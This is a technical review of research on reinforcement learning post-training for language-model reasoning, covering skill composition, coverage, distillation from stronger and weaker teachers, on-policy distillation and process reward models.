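Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a similar gap and looked for its cause. They pre-trained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen and could check each step. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first but then stalled, and it led to many invalid shortcuts. In this setting, reinforcement learning first made the simple steps more reliable (sharpening). The model then began to merge several steps into one valid larger step (composition) and reused it on other problems.

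In a repeat of the central test, Qwen3-4B had to simplify Boolean circuits. After GRPO, it found short, valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. Because the model had ordinary pre-training, the result is harder to dismiss as a product of an artificial starting point.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained no combined problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to explain that way. Its models trained on combined problems, which chained three to five algebra questions, but reinforcement learning improved them only if the earlier supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part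 examples. Without those examples, the models did not improve at all, even though they had the separate skills.

### Unfamiliar combinations in Countdown

Yuan and colleagues' harder problems are longer chains of the same kind, so a model could solve them by repeating one procedure. This is a weaker achievement than combining skills in an unfamiliar arrangement. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested the two abilities separately with Countdown.

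Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, they then solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

To test unfamiliar arrangements, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, along with its four-number extensions, such as A ÷ (B + C) + D. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, starting with the three-number one. Training taught it when to use them. The base model could already write expressions in these patterns, but it very rarely used them on the right puzzles, even when the researchers sampled far more answers than in training.

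The shape of a solution also affected how well the models learned it. Among four-number solutions whose main operation is a division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time with two numbers on each side, 77% with three on the left, and 61% with three on the right, as in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). All of these take three operations, so the number of steps doesn't explain the differences. Park and colleagues suggest that the last kind is hardest because the model has to write "A ÷" before it has worked out what to divide by.

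They looked for the same effect in a 32-billion-parameter model that writes formal proofs. The share of proofs with the heavier part at the end fell from 35% in its supervised training data to 29% in the proofs it wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning. This drop is consistent with their explanation, but they had no copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning may account for some of it.

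### Why some models never start

Qu's experiment shows most directly what happens when a model has all the parts of a solution but never combines them. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, applying F to 58214 gives 82145, and applying G to that result gives 12145. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G.

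Qu fine-tuned three small models until they performed F and G almost perfectly, without showing them any problem that mixed the two. Some copies then received 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed problems. All copies went through the same GRPO training, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives single-attempt accuracy before and after GRPO. The "after" figures are averages over three runs.

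| Model | No mixed examples | 100 mixed examples | 300 mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |

The two Qwen models had mastered both operations but learned nothing from reinforcement learning alone. Gemma improved, although it too had started with a score of zero on the test problems. Qu went back to the 2,000 training questions and found that, before training, Gemma had solved 6 of them at least once in 64 attempts at each. A few solvable questions may be enough to get learning started, even if the average success rate is close to zero.

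Qu draws two measurements from this. Full-solution support is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each step when told which step to take. If both are high, reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve. If the model can perform the steps but rarely completes a solution, reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them, as long as some attempts succeed. If it can't perform the steps either, it probably needs other training first.

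This explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. Yuan and colleagues' starting model already solved many two-function problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward, whereas Qu's Qwen models produced none. Successes also seem to have been missing in *Select and Improve*.

The evidence for the second measurement is weaker. After Qu gave 300 mixed examples to some models that had learned only F, their accuracy rose to no more than 0.5%. GRPO then raised it to between 17% and 40%. Before GRPO, these models failed almost every test of G on its own, although they used G correctly in some full solutions. A test of isolated steps can therefore miss a skill the model has. Qu also acknowledges that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage improves predictions once full-solution support is known.

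### Coverage in theory

The theory behind full-solution support concerns coverage, the probability that a base model gives to correct solutions. *The Coverage Principle* (Qu, Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the success of later training and of searching among sampled answers depends on coverage, and that cross-entropy loss alone doesn't capture coverage. Pre-training minimizes this loss, which is the average of −log P over the training text.

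A small example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose there are two problems, each with one correct solution, and two base models give those solutions the following probabilities:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average of −log P | Chance of a success in 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 3.00 | 56% on each |
| Model B | 90% | 0.3% | 2.96 | nearly 100% and 5% |

Model A is the better starting point for learning both problems because it will often get a reward on each, even though Model B has a slightly lower pre-training loss.

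*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, connects coverage to the computation that exploration requires. The basic reason is that if a correct solution has probability p, a model needs 1/p attempts on average to find one. For the five-step solution above, this means about 411 attempts when each step succeeds 30% of the time, and fewer than two at 90%.

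Coverage at the start of training doesn't determine what the model can eventually learn, because p can rise. Each time the model improves at a step that the hard problem shares with easier ones, it needs fewer attempts on average to solve the hard problem for the first time.

The theory has some practical support. Qu cites Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that a model with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning could end up worse after reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k predicted the final result much better than those scores did.

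### What pre-training has to supply

Nobody outside the company knows exactly which skills a commercial base model's pre-training covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. As in CoT-pass@k, an attempt counted only if both its steps and its answer were right.

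In the main experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then used GRPO to train the model on problems from one of several difficulty ranges. On problems of the kind seen in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The largest gains came from training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved. This raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The improvement reached 42%. When the training problems were too far beyond the base model's ability, the gains disappeared.

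Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles Yue and colleagues' results with reports of new ability, such as *ProRL*, because the studies tested problems at different distances from what the base model could do. They recommend training on problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within k attempts, and reselecting the problems as the model improves.

Another experiment tested whether reasoning learned in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, would carry over to another, such as teachers in a school. During pre-training, the models saw problems of every length in the first setting but only two-operation problems in the second. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the reasoning to it. At 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. Although 1% is a small share, it amounts to 100 million of the 10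 billion tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which the model keeps predicting the next token but on text closer to the target task. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. So when a model is far from producing its first correct solution, some of the computation may be better spent on worked solutions than on failed rollouts. These models were small and trained only on arithmetic, so we can't infer from them how best to divide the computation for a large model.

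### Creating the first successes

There are several ways to bring a hard problem within reach, and some of them give the model more than answer checks:

| Method | What it needs besides the original questions and answers | Is it still answer-only learning? |
|---|---|---|
| More rollouts on hard questions | Computation | Yes |
| Curriculum from easy to hard | Easier questions with answers | Yes |
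| Composed questions | A way of joining questions | Yes |
| Sub-problems | A breakdown of the problem, with an answer to each part | Only partly, because the breakdown gives away the plan |
| Hints from a solution | Part of a worked solution | No |
| Fine-tuning or mid-training on worked solutions | Complete worked solutions | No |

A curriculum works because the model's success rates change as it learns. Zhang and colleagues, for example, advise continually selecting problems at the edge of the model's ability. Yuan and colleagues' results show why this can work, since practice with two functions made problems with three and four solvable. But a curriculum requires a supply of problems of intermediate difficulty.

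*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes such problems by joining existing ones. For example, one question asks for the sum of the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. In the combined question, X is this sum, Y = X − 6, and Y replaces the number 1 in a second question. The second question's answer stays the same, so no one has to solve the combined question to get an answer key. A language model rewrites the questions and checks the result, but it provides no solutions for the trained model to copy.

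The method addresses questions that have become too easy, which is the opposite of the problem at the start of this section. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 MATH questions, the model came to answer about 75% of them correctly in every rollout and only about 5% in none. Joining the easy questions together made them informative again. This doesn't directly help with a question that the model never solves, but it can strengthen skills that such a question needs.

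After training on pairs of questions, the models did much better on chains of three, which they had not practiced:

| Qwen3 base model | Trained on original questions | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Some of this gain may come from the models getting used to how the questions are joined, but they also improved on ordinary tests. After training on joined questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 27.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 23.3% after training on the original questions with the same number of questions and updates. Placing two unrelated questions in one prompt made the model worse, so the benefit seems to come from having to use the result of one question in the next.

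Xu and colleagues then trained the same model on original questions, pairs and chains of three in turn. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 23.3% to 33.0% and then 37.9%. Each stage added training time, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to greater depth. When they trained separate models on one depth each, the model trained on chains of three averaged 29.8% across six tests, slightly below the 30.3% for pairs. This suggests that the order matters, or that the model needs practice with pairs before longer chains are useful. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also supports training on composed tasks, because practice on them improved the separate skills too, while practice on the separate skills was not always enough for the model to combine them.

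The opposite approach is to break a hard problem into parts and train on those. Wang and colleagues did a simple version of this by training on single operations, where a program could supply the answer to every part. For an ordinary mathematics problem, a person or another model would first have to find a useful way to divide it, which may be the hardest part of solving it. A related approach is to reward the steps within one long attempt, which requires a way to judge each step.

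Hints and worked solutions are the most direct help, and a small number can be enough. In Qu's experiment, 100 mixed examples got both Qwen models started. The reward still checked only the result, but the models had learned from written solutions how to combine the operations. Researchers can say that answer checks taught a model to compose skills only if they know its earlier training didn't include examples of the combination.

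## What does learning from a stronger model's reasoning add?

DeepSeek trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in two ways, and it scored much higher after learning from a stronger model's outputs than after reinforcement learning alone. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024. Supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning, brought it to 72.6%.

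### Copying against zero RL

*DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores for the two versions of the model:

| Test | After zero RL | After fine-tuning on R1's output |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The zero-RL model scored lower with the most common of its 64 answers than the distilled model did with a single attempt.

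DeepSeek's zero-RL run was not the best possible on this base model. *DAPO* later reached 50% with it, though that is still more than 20 points below the fine-tuned model. The comparison is less fair on compute, because the fine-tuning run needed little only after the teacher, a model with 671 billion parameters, had already been trained with its own reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six models in this way:

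| Student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it on science and programming. It seems to have learned from R1's traces how to work through a competition problem, but not to have gained the wider knowledge of a large model.

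DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone need enormous amounts of computation and may still do worse than distilled ones. But it also concluded that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, because a distilled model can only copy what its teacher already does.

### Does copying add ability?

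A higher score on one attempt could again mean only that the model has become more reliable. Yue and colleagues therefore measured pass@k for the 7-billion-parameter student, which DeepSeek had made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and compared it with that base model and with the zero-RL model from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which has the same base. As usual, the base model caught up with the zero-RL model as the number of attempts, k, grew. The distilled model stayed clearly above the base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike RLVR, gives the student new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

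However, one model was trained on 800,000 samples written with a far larger model, while the other practiced only on MATH questions. The comparison doesn't show that copying would still widen coverage if both methods used the same questions and the same amount of computation. But distilled models also had much higher expansion rates in *MATH-Beyond*, which also suggests that copying widens coverage.

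Neither result explains where the reasoning came from. R1 learned most of it from answer checks, partly through R1-Zero, whose traces were used for R1's initial fine-tuning. R1's solutions are new to the student, but they add nothing that R1 didn't already have, so how a model learns to reason without a teacher is still a question about R1's own training.

### How little data can suffice

Two projects from early 2025 suggest that a student model often needs very few examples to learn to copy a stronger model's reasoning. It should need a lot of them if copying teaches it something entirely new.

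In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, with reasoning traces written by one of Google's Gemini models, and picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Fine-tuning on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, or one more problem out of 30, while 1,000 examples picked at random gave 36.7%. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same starting model on 817 examples and reached 57.1%.

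*LIMO* argues that pre-training has already given such a model the mathematics it needs, and that a few good traces show it how to use that knowledge over a long solution. This fits the evidence that base models already contain much of the reasoning that later training brings out. The two results may therefore not hold for other models. Both projects started from a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics, and a weaker model might have had much less to bring out.

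*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examined which features of the traces matter. The researchers damaged the traces in various ways before fine-tuning on them. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points compared with training on correct ones, and removing words such as "wait" also made little difference. Shuffling or deleting steps, so that one no longer followed from another, did much more harm. The student models seem to have learned how to structure a long solution, with its checks and changes of direction, and to have relied on mathematics they had already learned.

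Scores keep rising with far more than a thousand examples. In 2025 the American company Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a smaller model, on reasoning traces for 400,000 questions and reached 60% on AIME 2024. According to the company's *On-Policy Distillation*, after the first 50,000 to 100,000 questions, scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. On that trend, reaching 70% would take about 2 million questions in total, five times as many.

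At that scale, the choice of data matters in ways that are hard to guess. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts*, which led to a public set of 1.2 million examples. Drawing questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many, and sampling up to 16 solutions per question from the teacher also helped. Filtering out traces with wrong answers brought no significant gain, which is consistent with the finding about structure. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests.

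### When the teacher is too strong

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that student models with up to about 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or from the largest teacher models. They often learned more from shorter traces or from a teacher closer to their own size. Mixing long and short traces, or traces from large and small teachers, worked better than either kind alone.

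DeepSeek didn't compare its 1.5-billion-parameter student with one taught by an easier teacher, so the DeepSeek result is not a counterexample. A strong model's long trace may skip steps the student can't fill in, or depend on catching mistakes the student wouldn't notice.

Another problem affects students of any size. In fine-tuning, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but when it works alone, it has to continue its own. Suppose that once in every 2,000 tokens, on average, a student makes a slip that its teacher never makes. About 86% of its 4,000-token traces will then contain at least one such slip, after which the student is in a situation that its training never covered. One error can lead to others, and the risk grows with the length of the trace.

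### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. One step runs as follows:

1. The student writes a rollout, as in RLVR.
2. The teacher reads the rollout and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have written that token after the same preceding text. This takes a single pass, since the teacher writes nothing itself.
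3. Each token gets a score, log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. The update uses that score as the token's coefficient, where GRPO would use the advantage of the whole rollout.

Averaged over the tokens that the student might have written, this score is the negative of a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

reverse KL = Σ P_student(v) × log(P_student(v) / P_teacher(v))

The sum runs over every possible next token v. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows when the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. It is called "reverse" because each term is weighted by the student's probability. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimizes the forward divergence, which uses the teacher's probabilities as weights.

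Take the apple question again, and suppose the student has written "23 − 20 =" and continues with "13" and a full stop. The probabilities here are invented:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 50% | 1% | −3.91 |
| . | 80% | 90% | +0.12 |

The update greatly reduces the probability of "13" and barely changes that of the full stop. The student gave the other 50% of its probability to "3", and the teacher gave "3" 99%, so writing "3" would have scored +0.68. The reverse KL at that position is therefore 0.5 × 3.91 − 0.5 × 0.68, or about 1.61.

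RLVR would have given both tokens the same coefficient. Supervised fine-tuning would have trained the student only on the teacher's "3", and never on how to continue after writing "13".

| | Fine-tuning on teacher's text | RLVR | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Teacher | Student | Student |
| Feedback | On every token | One reward per attempt | On every token |
| What it requires | Texts by the teacher | An answer key or tests | The teacher's token probabilities |

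The method works without an answer key and can learn from unfinished rollouts. It requires the teacher's probabilities, so it is easiest to use with open models.

Each token's score covers only that token, not its consequences. Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A small student model treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher model gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the earlier text. This is a form of credit assignment that doesn't require training a separate step scorer.

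### What it costs

Alibaba compared the methods when it trained Qwen3 in 2025, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that it had already fine-tuned on a teacher's output. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the results:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher's output | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
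| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave higher scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU time. Alibaba also reports that distillation raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it at 90.0%. Alibaba takes this as a sign that the student could solve a wider range of problems, but the difference is only one problem.

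Thinking Machines Lab then ran a similar experiment, raising its model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. It estimates that this took a ninth of the computation that further fine-tuning would have needed to reach the same score, or a thirtieth if the computation for the teacher to write new traces is included. Both ratios depend on the extrapolation to 2 million questions, because the company didn't run the fine-tuning that far. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the student's size, which worked slightly better as the teacher than the 32-billion-parameter model the company used to estimate the computation.

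Thinking Machines Lab made a cleaner comparison with reinforcement learning by using one base model throughout. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the trained model's performance in fewer than 10 steps. Because teaching also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, the company estimates that it took 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning.

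That saving applies only when the teacher already exists, because training it took the 70 steps of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab offers a sensible explanation for the saving: reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and a student that is shown the strategy can skip the search.

In another run, the company trained the student on a single question, a limit from calculus, with 5,120 rollouts in all. The student came close to its teacher's AIME score. One question can't contain the mathematics needed for a competition, so the student must have already learned it. It presumably picked up a general way of working from this run. This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, at least in a run as short as the teacher's.

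### Merging several teachers

Model developers now use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models. They train separate copies of a model with reinforcement learning, for example one for mathematics and one for programming, and then distill them all into one student. Ma and colleagues (2026) call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers have adopted it.

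The usual alternatives are to train one model on all the tasks at once, to train it on one after another, or to average the specialists' parameters. With distillation, each question goes to the teacher for its subject, and the student learns from that teacher's scores. The Chinese company Xiaomi combined them with an ordinary outcome reward, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026):

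coefficient = log(P_teacher / P_student) + α × outcome advantage

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models, each with 250 billion parameters, into one student model. The developers didn't fine-tune the student on the specialists' text because it would then get no guidance after its own mistakes. They expected this to hurt most in a model that has to work in every subject. Each question needs only one specialist as its teacher, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of specialists. The resulting model matched or beat the best specialist in most subjects.

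The merging can work better in some areas than in others. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student nearly matched its teacher in finance but fell well short in medicine and tool use, where the teachers had learned by supervised fine-tuning. Averaging the teachers' changes into the student's parameters before distillation helped a good deal. *Train4Merge* (2026) directly compared teachers trained by reinforcement learning with fine-tuned teachers. The fine-tuned teachers had the higher average, but their students averaged 58.97% over three areas, against 60.04% for students of the teachers trained by reinforcement learning. The gap is small, and in reasoning the students of fine-tuned teachers did better.

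It is also unsettled whether the student has to write the text it trains on. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed text matched the multi-teacher method, and merging parameters alone recovered most of the gains.

### Teachers that are too different or wrong

A score shows how unlikely a token is under the teacher model, but not which token the student should have written instead. This matters little if the two models are similar, because the student will soon try a token that the teacher rates as more likely. If the models are very different, the student may rarely write anything to which the teacher assigns a high probability.

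Scores can also fall much further below zero than they can rise above it. A token to which the student gives a 50% probability can score at most log(1/0.5), or +0.69. If the teacher gives that token a one-in-a-million probability, it scores −13.1, so a few such tokens can dominate an update.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with two different teachers. The student improved steadily with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a teacher from its own series. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much stronger model that reasons in a different style, training broke down within about 100 steps and the responses grew without limit. A 7-billion-parameter student of the stronger teacher did somewhat better, and its average on a group of mathematics tests rose from 19.0% to 25.7%. But the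 same model averaged 43.4% when trained using GRPO without a teacher.

They propose taking the teacher's most likely next token at every point in the student's text and training the student toward it. The student still practices on its own mistakes, but it also learns what the teacher would have written next. This method reached 45.6% when combined with GRPO and with the teacher's influence gradually reduced over the run. That is only about 2 points better than GRPO alone, so the experiment shows the problem more clearly than it shows that the remedy works.

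On-policy distillation has a version of the coverage problem that limits RLVR, because a student can't be scored on a token it never writes. Thinking Machines Lab says that supervised fine-tuning can make new tokens possible, while training with reverse KL only shifts probability among tokens the student already produces. For this reason, the lab first fine-tuned its student on a teacher's traces.

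Teachers can also be mistaken, so a low reverse KL doesn't guarantee that the student's text is right. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a low value always corresponds to text the teacher assigns high probability to. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the teacher's scores can mislead the student. They can discourage a correct solution because the teacher would have taken a different route, or fail to discourage a mistake because the teacher assigns high probability to it.

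Their solution is to check the answers and let a rollout count only when the check and the teacher agree:

| Student's answer | Teacher finds the rollout more likely than the student does | Teacher finds it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Learn from the teacher | Ignore |
| Wrong | Ignore | Learn from the teacher |

They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher. The student averaged 46.9 over six tests, compared with 44.0 after plain on-policy distillation. Both versions made the student worse at following formatting instructions. With responses limited to 1,024 tokens, plain distillation also lowered the student's MATH score from 27.5 to 25.1, but with a limit of about 8,000 it raised the score from 41.1 to 49.8. The student had picked up its teacher's longer style, and the tighter limit probably cut its solutions short. Checking the answers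 also requires an answer key, and not needing one was an advantage of plain distillation.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model for it to learn from, and imitating a weaker one can make it worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Plain on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

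They then had the student learn from the change that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher. This requires a copy of the teacher from before that training, and the score for each token becomes:

score = log(P_teacher after RL / P_teacher before RL)

Suppose the student gives a useful token a probability of 80%, and reinforcement learning raised the small teacher's probability for it from 10% to 30%. Plain distillation compares the trained teacher with the student, so the token scores log(0.3/0.8), or −0.98, and becomes less likely. The new score compares the teacher's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning, which gives log(0.3/0.1), or +1.10, and makes the token more likely.

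There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. If reinforcement learning maximizes a reward r minus β times the divergence from the starting model, then at the optimum

log(P_after / P_before) = r/β − constant

where the constant is the same for every response to a given question. The two copies of the teacher therefore contain the reward itself, up to scale. A real training run stops short of the optimum, so in practice the ratio is only an approximation.

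With these scores, the 7-billion-parameter student rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. Another student, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU hours. Feng and colleagues compare this with a project that ran reinforcement learning directly on the same model and got a similar result using 32 GPUs for at least a week, or more than 5,000 GPU hours. The 32 GPU hours don't include training the small teacher.

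*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, which creates a teacher by adding the difference between two small models' outputs to the output of the student's own starting model. When the small models were a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, the student, Qwen3-8B, averaged 51.8% on four sets of competition problems. That is higher than its average when it imitated the small model directly (46.5%) and the small model's own score (48.8%).

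"Weak" here refers to size, because the student initially scored only 17.0%. The student, Qwen3-8B, ran in non-thinking mode, in which it answers without a long trace. Alibaba had also trained it to write long traces, so part of the gain may come from recovering that skill. A stricter test used two models weaker than the student, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and without the extra reinforcement learning. The student's average rose to 23.0%.

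If the change that reinforcement learning makes to a small model also improves a larger one, at least part of what the small model learned must be more general than how to solve particular problems. It may have learned, for example, when to check a result or try another approach.

### Copying first, then reinforcement learning

When fine-tuning on traces comes before reinforcement learning, its value depends on what it does to the model that reinforcement learning starts from.

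*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case against relying on copying. In one task, an 11-billion-parameter model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning under the old rule raised accuracy under the new one from 11.5% to 15.0%, while more supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, where the test replaced compass directions with "left" and "right", reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

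These are large effects, but the title claims more than they support. The fine-tuning examples were short, fixed answers, which say little about how to adapt when a rule changes. Long reasoning traces may teach more. Liu, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a strong model's mathematics traces and then tested it on other subjects:

| Model | ARC-Challenge (school science) | GPQA | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) |
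|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | 11.1 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on traces | 73.1 | 20.2 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 77.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

The gains from fine-tuning on traces clearly carried over to other subjects, though less well than those from GRPO. Some of the improvement from each method must come from answering in the right format, because the untrained model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

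Chu and colleagues also found that they needed fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning failed when they applied it to the model directly, because the model didn't produce answers in a form that the checker could read. A cold start can teach a model to do this, but not every model needs one, since zero RL has worked on many others.

How much copying to do first is harder to judge, because a high score after fine-tuning doesn't reliably lead to a high one after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO. Models fine-tuned only on short traces often scored better before reinforcement learning but worse after it. With the same amount of fine-tuning, going through half of the examples twice worked better than going through all of them once, both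 before and after reinforcement learning.

Pass@k at large k and how well the model predicted reasoning traces it had not trained on were both much better guides to the final result than single-attempt accuracy. A model fine-tuned on short, uniform traces can become accurate on one attempt while its attempts grow more alike, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer different solutions to choose from. A developer who picks the starting model by its single-attempt accuracy may therefore pick the one that reinforcement learning can improve least.

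## How is a process reward model built and tested?

On-policy distillation can penalize a correct step because the teacher would have taken another route. A process reward model (PRM) is meant to judge the step itself. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it as a model that computes

p_t = PRM(question and steps 1 to t − 1, step t)

where p_t is the probability that step t is correct. An outcome reward model (ORM) instead reads a whole response and estimates the probability that its final answer is correct. Developers usually make either kind by fine-tuning a language model on labeled solutions. For a PRM, somebody or something has to label the steps.

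### Two meanings of a step score

A high score for a step can mean either that the step is correct or that the solution is likely to succeed from there. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a model of each kind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Both models gave a score after every step, but the outcome reward model (ORM) predicted whether the solution would reach the right answer, while the process reward model (PRM) predicted whether the steps so far were correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some papers use "PRM" for models that estimate the chance of eventual success.

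The two meanings often agree, but not always:

| Step | Is it correct? | Is the solution likely to succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| In the apple question, a model that habitually rechecks its work writes 23 − 20 = 13 | No | Yes, because it will probably notice |
| Asked to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, a model rewrites tan 100° as sin 100° / cos 100° | Yes | No, because the hard part is still to come |

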